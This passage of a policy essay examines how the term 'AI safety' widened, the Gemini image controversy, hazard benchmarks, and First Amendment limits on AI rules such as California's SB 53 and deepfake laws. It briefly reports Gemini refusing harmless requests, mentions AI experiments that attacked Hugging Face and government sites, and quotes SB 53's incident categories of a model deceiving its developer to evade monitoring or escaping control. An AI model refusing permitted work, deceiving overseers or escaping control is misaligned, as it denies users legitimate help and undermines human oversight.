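It is harder to say how much of this opposition is backlash and how much was there before. Sacks was already accusing effective-altruist billionaires of seeking "Global AI Governance" in 2025, well before anyone proposed to embed METR, so the letter did not create his distrust, though it gave him a specific target and a memorable comparison. His influence may matter more than his reasons. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reported that people inside AI laboratories feared the public would come to hear warnings about catastrophic risk as anti-Trump politics.

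Sacks would leave AI to product liability and market pressure. In the theory's terms this is desecuritization, a return to ordinary measures, although he argues for it by raising an alarm of his own. This approach may not protect speech, however. Constantin notes that from December 9, 2026 the European Union applies strict liability to standalone software, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was at fault. A company that may have to pay for harm caused by its chatbot's answers has a good reason to make the chatbot refuse more questions, even if no evaluator is involved.

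## Three proposals for the word "safety": narrow it, keep it broad, or drop emergency language

By 2026 people were using "safety" for almost anything that can go wrong with AI, which made it easy for Sacks to describe AI evaluators as a new version of the trust and safety teams he accused of censorship. Fewer people used to talk about "AI safety", and most of them meant something narrower by it. Some of those earlier users want to reserve the phrase for catastrophic risk again, while others think the broad meaning is right and worth defending. Another group of critics objects more to the sense of emergency that often comes with the word than to its breadth.

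### How the word widened

For most of the decade before 2024, few people used the phrase "AI safety" apart from a small group worried about catastrophic risk, according to Albergotti (2024) in the Semafor article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. Researchers who studied biased algorithms or surveillance considered their work separate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, agree that the phrase has had this narrow meaning from the start, but they would like people to stop using it that way. They cite the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's first organisations, which justified its work by warning that an AI system's incentives could "catastrophically conflict" with what people want.

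A broader usage also existed early on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose lead author was Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, set much of the field's technical agenda. It described the problem as unintended and harmful behaviour by badly designed systems, whether or not the harm was catastrophic. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) discusses "the vagueness of safety" and treats safety as a political matter that calls for public deliberation.

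Internet companies had their own use of the word "safety". In the podcast *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan*, Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer (2025) discuss how trust and safety grew out of the bulletin boards of the 1980s and 1990s. When internet companies began to release chatbots and image generators, they already had departments with experience writing rules about hateful or sexual material. Google moved about 90 percent of an AI ethics group, the Responsible Innovation Team, into its Trust and Safety department. Sullivan, who runs an industry partnership on trust and safety, says some of the people Twitter and other companies laid off from such teams now work on AI. His account supports Sacks's claim about personnel better than the Foundation for Freedom Online's example of Aviv Ovadya does, although Sullivan was talking about people who handle content, not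 people who test models for dangerous abilities.

Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, gave the broad meaning official backing in a speech at the American embassy in London on November 1, 2023, the day before she attended a British summit on AI safety. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) granted that AI-designed biological weapons and large cyberattacks could endanger humanity's existence. But she said other threats also feel existential to the people they affect, such as a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, or a young father whom police wrongly imprison because of biased facial recognition. She then asked whether a flood of AI-made misinformation and disinformation was not "existential for democracy", and proposed that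 AI safety should mean addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk".

The redefinition was deliberate. A White House official's background note, archived by the American Presidency Project (2023), listed "Defining AI Safety" among the speech's main goals and bias, discrimination and misinformation among the harms to include. Harris had applied the strongest word in the catastrophic-risk vocabulary to a pensioner, a woman, a family and a political system. The first three examples have little to do with opinions. The last presents false speech as a threat to democracy's survival, which is plainly a securitizing move about speech. Someone who already suspected that safety meant speech control could quote it as proof.

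Harris announced the United States AI Safety Institute in the same speech. Albergotti reported that its remit ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days earlier, was similarly broad. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, found that "safety" in the order seemed to cover civil rights, job disruption, and biosecurity. Wang calls AI safety a *boundary object*, a term that different communities can work together on because each understands it in its own way. This probably explains much of the term's appeal to politicians. A civil-rights group and a biosecurity laboratory could both welcome the order without agreeing on what the danger was. But a boundary object also helps opponents, who can reject the whole package because they dislike one part.

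### Black Vikings and the Gemini episode

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate results. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) described outrage over Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to show white people. Google turned the feature off on February 22.

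The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He said Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when users asked for football players or someone walking a dog, but its engineers had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. Separately, he said, the model had become far more cautious than they intended and refused some harmless requests as though they were sensitive.

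The first mistake was a default that Google chose and then applied too widely, while the second was an excess of caution that nobody had wanted. An annoyed user could easily see both as the company's politics. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that the images often downplayed or even ignored white people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that the bias was "completely unacceptable", according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024). Pichai promised more red-teaming, among other remedies, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Companies also use red-teaming to test whether a system will help with weapons, so Google was responding to embarrassing pictures with the same method and vocabulary as people trying to prevent epidemics.

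Raghavan said Google had tried to avoid violent images, sexual images and depictions of real people. He explained the range of faces by saying that Gemini's users come from all over the world, and did not call it a safety measure. Other people connected it to AI safety. Two weeks later, Albergotti wrote that the field now counted decisions about ethnicity in image generators as part of AI safety, and that advocates feared such incidents would hurt their cause. Someone who had attended a White House advisory committee meeting that week told him of a similar worry, that "AI safety" would become another name for what conservatives call "woke AI". The episode is therefore weak evidence that safety rules produce strange pictures, but much better evidence that by early 2024 people would blame such pictures on safety.

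### One list for hate speech and weapons

Engineers who test chatbots usually begin with a hazard taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm to look for. MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI, has one of the most widely used. *AILuminate* (2025) describes its benchmark, which sorts twelve categories of dangerous text into physical hazards, nonphysical hazards and hazards that depend on context. Indiscriminate weapons, such as biological and nuclear ones, are a physical hazard, and hate is a nonphysical one. MLCommons says the benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, half of them public and half kept private for the official test.

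The combination has a sensible engineering reason. The benchmark's first version tests only a single question and reply, so it can detect only hazards that appear in the text of an answer. MLCommons left bias out because detecting it takes longer or repeated conversations. The remaining hazards, including weapons, all concern what a chatbot will write. The AI Alliance, an industry group that presents the benchmark as a trust and safety tool, says the hazards are mostly activities that are illegal in most places. That description fits nerve gas, but hateful speech is mostly lawful in the United States.

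The mixing matters more when the results are combined into a single grade. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings on AILuminate in normal use, and that all the models did worse when testers tried to trick them. A reader who sees only the rating can't tell whether a model lost marks for giving advice on pathogens or for writing an offensive joke. MLCommons offers the benchmark to purchasers, standards bodies and policymakers. If a government required a minimum overall rating before it would buy a chatbot, it would be setting both a rule about weapons and a rule about offensive speech, and a critic would be right to object that support for the weapons rule had got the speech rule adopted too.

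### Reserving the word for catastrophe

The simplest remedy is to use different names. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for well over a decade that advanced AI could cause human extinction, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making banks' lending software fair are different projects. He thought it was usually foolish to broaden a definition and wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit long concerned with existential risk, was milder, advising people to be precise and, if they are worried about deepfakes, to talk about deepfakes.

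Albergotti compared AI safety with workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects American workers from physical harm. Nobody expects it to also stop discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and reduce carbon emissions. He argued that the people who try to stop criminals from making biological weapons probably shouldn't also decide how diverse a chatbot's pictures are, because combining the two jobs exposes both to a toxic political argument.

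Some safety advocates worry that visible refusals teach users that "safety" means prudishness. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture in the style of Botticelli's *Venus* and is told that the request breaks a safety policy. The company may only be afraid of a lawsuit or bad press, but the user may remember the refusal when a biologist talks about safety. The company would probably cause less resentment if it admitted that it was protecting itself instead of claiming to protect the user.

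Advocates of separation therefore predict that many people who dislike content moderation would support a rule about pathogens on its own. On the four questions, they expect these people to accept the threat and the measure, and to have less reason to distrust a body that does not deal with their opinions. Britain and the United States have since tried something like this by taking "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes.

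Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that the two problems are continuous. Language models write both hate speech and bomb instructions because they learned from text that contained both. Developers also use many of the same methods against both, including further training on human preferences and filtering what users send and what the model returns. If a company can't make a model follow a minor rule, nobody should assume the model will follow a more serious one.

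This is a strong argument for studying mild and grave failures together, but it doesn't show which mild rules a company should impose. A laboratory could learn something about control by training a model never to mention cheese, then measuring how easily testers get it to break the rule. Almost no one would object to that rule. The two kinds of work can also share methods without sharing a name. Engineers do need to know what their colleagues are doing, since the AI Index also reports that training meant to improve one of safety, fairness or privacy tends to make others worse, but they can keep each other informed while working in teams with different titles.

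The more painful objection is that separation abandons people whom AI harms now. A test for weapons knowledge would not help Harris's pensioner. Defenders of the narrow meaning can answer that he needs insurance law and a regulator who enforces it. The United States has a separate agency for workplace discrimination, and few people think victims of discrimination go without help because safety inspectors have a narrow job. But this answer works only if someone funds the other agency. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson observed that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting trust and safety teams. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. If funders favor work labelled "safety", people who give up the label may lose funding.

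Separation also seems unlikely to satisfy the critics it is meant to win over. METR is close to what Yudkowsky and Albergotti wanted, since its tests have nothing to do with offensive jokes, but Sacks still objected to embedding such evaluators. Some of his reasons, such as his dislike of effective altruists and of government approval for models, would remain whatever the vocabulary, even if an advocate of separation may be right that years of loose usage had already done damage by then.

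Even supporters have found the advice hard to follow. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies under the single heading of safety, and its reviewers flagged the industry's military work as an emerging "current harm" risk. Aguirre's institute may have good reasons to care about military contracts, but a reader who sees that Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek all received failing grades for safety must look further to learn what kind of safety the reviewers meant.

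Harris's speech suggests an ordinary political reason for using "safety" broadly. A politician who wants several groups to support one policy has reason to choose a word they all already use. People on both sides of the argument suspect a hidden motive instead. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who study bias were broadening the word to stop work on preventing human extinction. Mike Solana, an executive at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, thought the confusion was deliberate and served people preoccupied with diversity.

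### Keeping the broad meaning

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thinks the narrow meaning of "safety" is the newer one. Nelson says academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithms would require, trust and safety teams built on their work, and this early work "always included a broad definition of safety". Nelson told Albergotti that the British government tried to narrow the term in 2023, when it set up an institute for technical questions about future advanced systems. On this view, Harris was defending an established usage.

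The history only partly supports Nelson. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest of eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, meaning data that is wrong or unusual enough to mislead a system. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, where the review places arguments about superintelligence. They conclude that most safety research concerns practical problems in existing systems.

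However, they searched for papers containing "robust" and "align" as well as "safe", so their count could include a paper on making an image classifier robust to bad labels even if its author had never used the phrase "AI safety". They also left out, as they acknowledge, the online forums where people worried about extinction do much of their writing. Their review shows that researchers worked on many kinds of safety, but it doesn't show what people meant by "AI safety". Nelson is right about the work researchers did, though Albergotti seems closer to the truth about how the phrase was used. It is too strong to say that "AI safety" has "always" had either meaning.

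Nelson's argument from rights doesn't depend on who used the phrase first. In the *Science* article, Nelson and Lazar wrote that when nobody restrains digital technology, people use it to gain wealth and power at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. If so, a system can be unsafe for someone without killing anybody. An algorithm that helps send an innocent man to prison seriously harms him even if it works perfectly for everyone else, and it seems arbitrary not to call that a safety failure because only one person suffered. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) records an attempt in November 2023 to bring safety and fairness researchers together around this idea. "Sociotechnical" means studying a system along with the people and institutions that use it.

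Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the fullest defence of the broad meaning. They propose that research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm of any size from AI systems. They defend this definition by asking which one would lead to less harm. A community that used theirs would choose projects and consult experts according to how much harm each could prevent. A community concerned only with catastrophe would ignore useful work on smaller harms, and might favour researchers who had learned to describe ordinary experiments as protection against future superintelligence.

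Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that catastrophe would lose priority by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority. If preventing an engineered epidemic is the best way to reduce harm, the broad safety community will work on that first. This is logically right, but it assumes that people can compare a measurable present harm with an unprecedented future one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that work on existing systems is easier to do and to assess, so funders may prefer it even when catastrophic risk deserves more attention. The two also suspect that catastrophe would not come first in a fair comparison, which gives anyone who thinks it should some reason to worry about a broad definition.

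They note in passing that safety research, in their sense, assumes that the outcome it tries to prevent is harmful, and that work challenging this assumption often falls outside the field. The assumption causes no difficulty for a nerve agent, but with misinformation or hateful speech, people disagree about whether a particular statement is harmful, or even false. Once a laboratory has put the statement into a hazard category, its safety researchers can measure how often a model produces it, but they have no particular reason to ask whether it belongs there. This is close to what Hansen and Nissenbaum call technification, the presentation of a political question as one for experts.

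Defenders of the broad meaning make their own prediction about trust. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that if safety comes to mean only existential risk, people who doubt that risk may resist safety measures altogether. Nelson pointed out that both parties worry about several of the harms in the broad definition, including damage to young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers. People should be more willing to trust an institution that protects them from harms they have seen happen.

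This appears to contradict the prediction that a narrow meaning would win more trust, but both could be true of different people. Someone who thinks extinction is science fiction may want help with fraud, while someone who resents content moderation may support only a rule about weapons. Of the four questions, whether the audience accepts the threat matters most for the narrow meaning. The broad meaning makes the threat easier to accept but gives people more reasons to object to the measures and to the body that would carry them out.

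A critic such as Sacks would say that the broad meaning allows speech control by design, which is hard to deny given that Harris's speech treated misinformation as a safety issue. But none of Nelson's three examples involves political opinion. A government could keep fraud, surveillance and wrongful imprisonment within "safety" and leave contested opinions out. People would then lose some protection against lies, which Harris evidently thought important, but they would have some reassurance that officials were not judging their views.

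Trust and safety workers have moved some way in this direction. Ravi Iyer, who worked on moderation at Meta, says on the podcast by Frazier and colleagues that his team could reduce hate speech as the company defined it, but people kept finding harm that the definition missed. For example, someone could stir up hatred simply by publicising a crime committed by a member of a group they disliked. Iyer came to think that deciding everything people may say is impossible and "illegitimate". He now prefers design changes that reduce harassment without anyone judging opinions, such as making accounts private by default or limiting how many strangers a new user can contact.

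Chatbot companies can use only part of this approach. Meta can slow down a stranger's messages without deciding whether they are true, because the stranger wrote them. When a chatbot answers a question about immigration, its developer has already influenced the answer through training, intentionally or not. A developer can avoid some prohibitions by letting users choose a tone or a point of view, but it can't avoid having defaults, as Google discovered with Gemini.

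### Distrusting the language of emergency

Other critics would change how people argue from danger. In 2020, the security scholar Nathan Sears proposed that governments adopt "existential security" as a framework. He argued that weapons and technology could now threaten humanity as a whole, but governments were still organised to protect separate nations. He openly used securitization theory to justify exceptional measures, with humanity as the referent object, or the thing to be protected. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with making explicit what researchers on existential risk usually leave unsaid, and then explain why it worries them. Olaf Corry also drew the distinction between the language of risk and the language of threat.

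Hobson and Corry ask who gets to speak for humanity. There is no world electorate, so anyone who claims to protect the species speaks from a particular country or institution, usually a powerful one, and they fear that its interests will pass for everyone's. They also object to treating risks as threats, because conditions that might allow harm are everywhere, and emergency measures against them could spread without limit. Their most extreme example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading towards surveillance of the entire planet and pre-emptive policing of individuals.

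Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, approach the problem from engineering. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established safety methods with vague substitutes that carry the same names. They are concerned mainly with military AI, and they argue that talk of an arms race with China and of speculative existential dangers has let companies deploy unreliable systems.

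Their model is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed methods for analysing the risks of nuclear power. Starr separated two jobs that AI companies tend to combine: engineers estimate how likely a system is to hurt people, while society decides through its democratic institutions how much of that risk to tolerate. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life. Safety engineers still work with numbers of this kind. At the strictest level in common use, a protective system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

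In their frameworks, AI companies promise that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but Khlaaf and Myers West complain that these promises include no number and no definition of "catastrophe". They also deny that anything can be safe in general. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, and no certificate covers vehicles in general. By that standard, a single safety rating for a general-purpose chatbot means very little, whether or not the rating covers jokes as well as weapons.

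Khlaaf and Myers West quote Vice President JD Vance's remark that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building, including "reliable power plants". Power plants are reliable largely because engineers have worried about safety for decades. They argue that Vance could treat safety as fussing because the AI industry had separated the word from the work of making machines dependable. If they are right, using the word more for tested equipment and published limits, and less for scenarios, would lead people to respect safety more.

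Brian Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, has almost the opposite worry, that safety language wins consent too easily. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) called Harris's broad definition smart politics but feared that it would turn large questions into administrative ones. He drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of the Truman administration, which promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from the "lawless violence" of white mobs. Murakawa argues that this wording made lawful violence by the state look legitimate. Reformers then worked on fair procedures and modern police forces while the prison system grew. Chen thought activists might likewise win the right to audit AI systems but lose the chance to ask whether companies should collect the data or replace the workers at all.

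Chen's institute, Data & Society, has not abandoned the word, and its *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* recommends readings in favour of a broad version. But later research gives Chen's worry some support. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 public documents about safety from three leading chatbot companies. They found that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, their users and governments without making clear who would answer for a failure. The companies also described risks as urgent and growing, but the solution they offered was more monitoring and testing under their own control.

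The difficulty with giving up emergency language is that ordinary politics may be too slow. Amodei thought the takeover he warned of might be only six to twelve months away, and legislatures often need longer than that to pass a bill. Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that the United States set limits for nuclear power during an arms race. But a reactor takes years to build and stays where it is, while companies release new AI models every few months and anyone can copy the ones they publish. In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West also dismissed as speculative the idea that AI systems might act harmfully by themselves, a position that became harder to defend after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident.

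Demanding numbers is also a problem when there is no data to calculate them from. Starr could estimate deaths from nuclear power because engineers understood how pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records for a model that helps a terrorist make a virus, and a regulator who waited for them might not act until after an epidemic. Critics of emergency language can fairly respond that the public should hear about this ignorance, and that a company shouldn't hide it behind confident words such as "safe".

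Rita Floyd's conditions for a just securitization count against many uses of emergency language but don't support a general rule against it. They require a real and existential threat, a legitimate thing to protect, and a response that fits. Planetary surveillance in the name of human survival would protect something legitimate, but it would be very hard to defend as a fitting response while any milder measure might work. Harris's claim about disinformation fails the first condition unless someone can show that false stories made with AI threaten democracy's existence and not just its quality. A wrongful imprisonment is a grave injustice, but courts already have the power to correct it, so it calls for no exceptional measures. Testing models before release for their ability to help with biological weapons could meet all three conditions if the evidence of danger is good.

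Floyd's conditions don't settle who decides whether a claim has met them, which is the point that troubles Hobson and Corry most. A company that wants its rivals regulated will find the threat real and the measure fitting, and so will a government that wants more control over AI. Starr's division of labour partly solves this problem, because it lets engineers raise the alarm but not decide how much danger the public must accept or how much freedom it should give up to avoid it. This division would work even if the danger were as urgent as Amodei believes, because legislators can vote within days when they are frightened enough. But they need someone to tell them honestly what the tests found and how much is still unknown.

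## Which AI safety rules restrict speech?

A law against fake videos of politicians restricts what people can make with AI, while a law that makes an AI company report a cyberattack by one of its models doesn't change what the company's chatbot may write. Politicians defend both as safety measures, so anyone worried about speech control has to look at what each rule makes a company do. Most disputes so far are American and depend on the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech.

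### The First Amendment ideas involved

The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. A chatbot that refuses to write a joke doesn't violate anyone's constitutional rights, and the company may itself have a constitutional right to set the rule behind the refusal. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate political posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts on technical grounds, but Masnick (2026), who covers technology law at Techdirt, notes that the justices also made clear that the First Amendment protects content moderation. A government that ordered companies to moderate less would therefore also face constitutional problems.

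Four ideas matter for AI:

- A *content-based* rule applies to speech because of its topic or message. Judges usually give such a rule "strict scrutiny", which means the government must prove that it serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive method would work. Judges are especially suspicious of a rule that penalises only one side of an argument.
- A *prior restraint* stops speech before anyone can hear it, instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and quick access to a judge, and put the burden of proof on the censor.
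- *Compelled speech* is speech that the government forces someone to make. Courts tolerate this more readily when a business has to disclose plain facts about what it sells.
- *Retaliation* is official punishment for protected speech. It can include cancelling a government contract because the contractor criticised the government.

Judges have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. Barthold (2026), of the policy group TechFreedom, argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that they do. Barthold thinks the alternative is worse because it would let the government decide what AI may say.

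*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead and wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She left the question open rather than ruling that chatbots' words have no protection, and she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question in this case.

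Even if a chatbot's answers are speech, the government can regulate some of them. The First Amendment has generally not protected people who knowingly help someone else commit a particular crime, and a free speech challenge to a rule against giving instructions for releasing a nerve agent would be weak. Disputes over broader rules are harder to resolve.

| Instrument | Does it depend on content? | Who decides? | What appeal exists? |
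|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and published safety plans (California's SB 53) | Slightly. Companies must describe certain risks, including help with weapons, but the state does not set their models' answers | The company writes the plan, and the state attorney general enforces the law | The attorney general must seek penalties in court, where the company can defend itself |
| Pre-release review for weapons and cyber capability | Partly. Testers may read answers about weapons, but they are measuring abilities | The government, or testers working for it | Little is needed if the results are advisory. A power to block release would call for quick court review |
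| Licensing | It depends on the conditions attached to the licence | The licensing agency | Whatever the statute provides. If the licence covers speech, the *Freedman* safeguards apply |
| Limits on open model weights | Usually not. A limit can depend on a model's size or abilities | The agency that sets the limit | A court challenge, with the status of weights as speech unsettled |
| Political deepfake bans (California's AB 2839) | Yes, on topic, truth and viewpoint | A judge, after a complaint from the government or almost any recipient | An ordinary appeal, once someone has sued |
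| Companion chatbot rules (California's SB 243) | Partly. They cover suicide, sexual material for minors, and disclosure | The company designs the safeguards, and injured users can sue | A defence in court and an ordinary appeal |
| Conditions on government purchases | Yes, if they concern ideology | The purchasing agency | A contract claim, or a First Amendment claim if officials retaliate |

### Incident reports and published plans

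California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is close to what people who want a narrow meaning of "safety" have asked for. According to an unofficial copy of the text, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The definition does not include misinformation, bias or offensive speech.

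The definition also excludes information from a model if people can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A chatbot that repeats an alarming paragraph from a chemistry textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk in the law's sense. Andreessen and Mchangama fear that safety rules will gradually extend to ordinary knowledge, and this exclusion limits that tendency.

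The law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

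None of these duties sets rules for what a company's chatbot may say. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft, the bill set no particular standards for the plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed the risks. Companies must also disclose any general restrictions on how people may use a model, but they decide what those restrictions are. The disclosure should help users who want to know about content moderation.

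The secrecy provisions are a better reason for distrust. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Starting in 2027, the state will publish anonymised summaries. Publishing details of a weakness could help attackers, but a citizen who suspects that officials are using the reports for another purpose will have little way to check.

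A company could still object that SB 53 compels it to speak, and a recent ruling on climate disclosures suggests how judges might respond. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reported on November 9 that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had let the state demand some emissions data from large companies but had blocked other climate disclosures. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), companies probably have to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts about their business. The state probably can't make them publish reports on climate-related financial risk, because those require uncertain predictions and value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject.

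The ruling was preliminary and did not concern AI. By analogy, though, SB 53's incident reports look fairly safe from a legal challenge, because a company can report that a model broke into a server without giving an opinion about AI's effect on humanity's future. The risk assessments are more exposed, since they are predictions about a politically disputed subject. California would have two decent replies. First, SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and methods, while the judges objected that the climate law imposed a framework. Second, the judges thought the state could have encouraged voluntary climate reports, but the legislature found that AI companies already published safety plans voluntarily and that the reporting was still inconsistent.

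Another case may help answer the question. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing it. A district judge refused to block the law. On appeal, the state argues that transparency for the public is "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026, and Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of November 28.

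### Review, licences and open weights

A reporting law lets the company decide whether to release a model. Pre-release review, which the federal government has adopted in one form, lets someone else examine the model first. If the examiners only test whether the model can attack a computer network or help make a pathogen, and report the results to the company and the government, the review should have little effect on lawful speech. If they can also delay the release until they are satisfied, the review starts to resemble a prior restraint. A short deadline, a fixed list of dangers and a quick hearing before a judge would reduce that resemblance.

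Rules about AI development have less to do with speech. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out that the attack on Hugging Face, like others in the summer of 2026 on government websites in Australia and the United States, came from badly designed experiments. The companies had not yet released the models to the public, so rules about release would have applied too late. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research. A rule requiring companies to keep experimental models off the open internet resembles a rule for a biology laboratory, and it doesn't limit the answers users can get.

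Protocols that covered the values companies teach their models would be different. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that the documents setting out a model's values offer the most influence over alignment, but that the First Amendment is an obstacle to regulating their contents. A state could probably require a company to follow the document it had published, but it would have much more difficulty dictating the document's instructions to a chatbot about abortion.

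Licensing is a more serious restriction because it makes releasing a model without permission illegal. The hardest case is a licence for open model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. When a company publishes them, anyone can run the model on their own computer. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

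A limit on open weights can burden speech even if it never mentions speech. People who dislike a company's refusals can download an open model and remove them, so open weights are among the best protections users have against speech control by a few companies. But a terrorist can remove the refusals too, and nobody can recall the copies, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to prevent an attack. A limit that applied only to models with a demonstrated ability to help with mass-casualty weapons would leave most of the protection in place, whereas one based on size alone would also restrict harmless models.

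Preston Byrne, a lawyer who represents American companies against foreign internet regulators, objects to the whole approach. The day after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, Byrne (2026), in *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, compared them with the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising group founded in 2019 to address "digital safety". The House Judiciary Committee accused that group of using advertisers' collective power to influence moderation at Twitter. Byrne also rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, writing that "financial accounting fraud is not a constitutional right; speech is." He adds that American law generally protects software development as expression unless the developer intends to commit or assist a crime. He notes that Amodei's plan begins with voluntary cooperation but ends with regulation for companies that won't cooperate.

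Byrne is right about the compulsion, which Amodei stated openly. Byrne's comparison with advertisers is weaker, because the advertising group dealt with content from the beginning, namely what appeared next to its members' advertisements. That comparison and the line about accounting fraud would fit evaluators who graded political answers, but not those confined to weapons and cyberattacks. His best point is about software, although courts that protect code as expression have still allowed governments to regulate what the code does.

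Byrne also says there is no evidence that AI will destroy humanity, or that total state control would be the right response if the risk were real. He suggests that someone could equally argue for forcing Anthropic to publish its weights, as a "Second Amendment for AI". That would compel publication on a far larger scale than anything in SB 53.

### Rules on what AI may produce

Laws against political deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of candidates or officials, plainly restrict speech. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire as "Mr Reagan", posted a video parodying Kamala Harris's presidential campaign with an AI imitation of her voice. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the voice called Harris "the ultimate diversity hire" and Kohls labelled the video as parody. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced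 the video and in September signed two laws, and Kohls sued within minutes. AB 2839 let people sue over deceptive election content, and AB 2655 required large platforms to take it down.

Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2839 in August 2025. In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he found that the law depended on content, because it covered only deceptive material on certain political subjects. He also found that it discriminated by viewpoint, because a fake video could be illegal if it made a candidate look worse but not if it made the same candidate look better.

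Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten the integrity of elections, citing the fake robocalls in Joe Biden's voice that urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the 2024 primary. But he objected to California's law because it covered speech that was merely "reasonably likely" to cause harm and let almost any recipient sue, which in his words "allows almost anyone to act as a censorship czar." He suggested narrower versions, such as a ban on lies about when and where to vote, or a law under which only candidates actually harmed by unprotected falsehoods could sue. He also thought California had not shown that fact-checking would fail.

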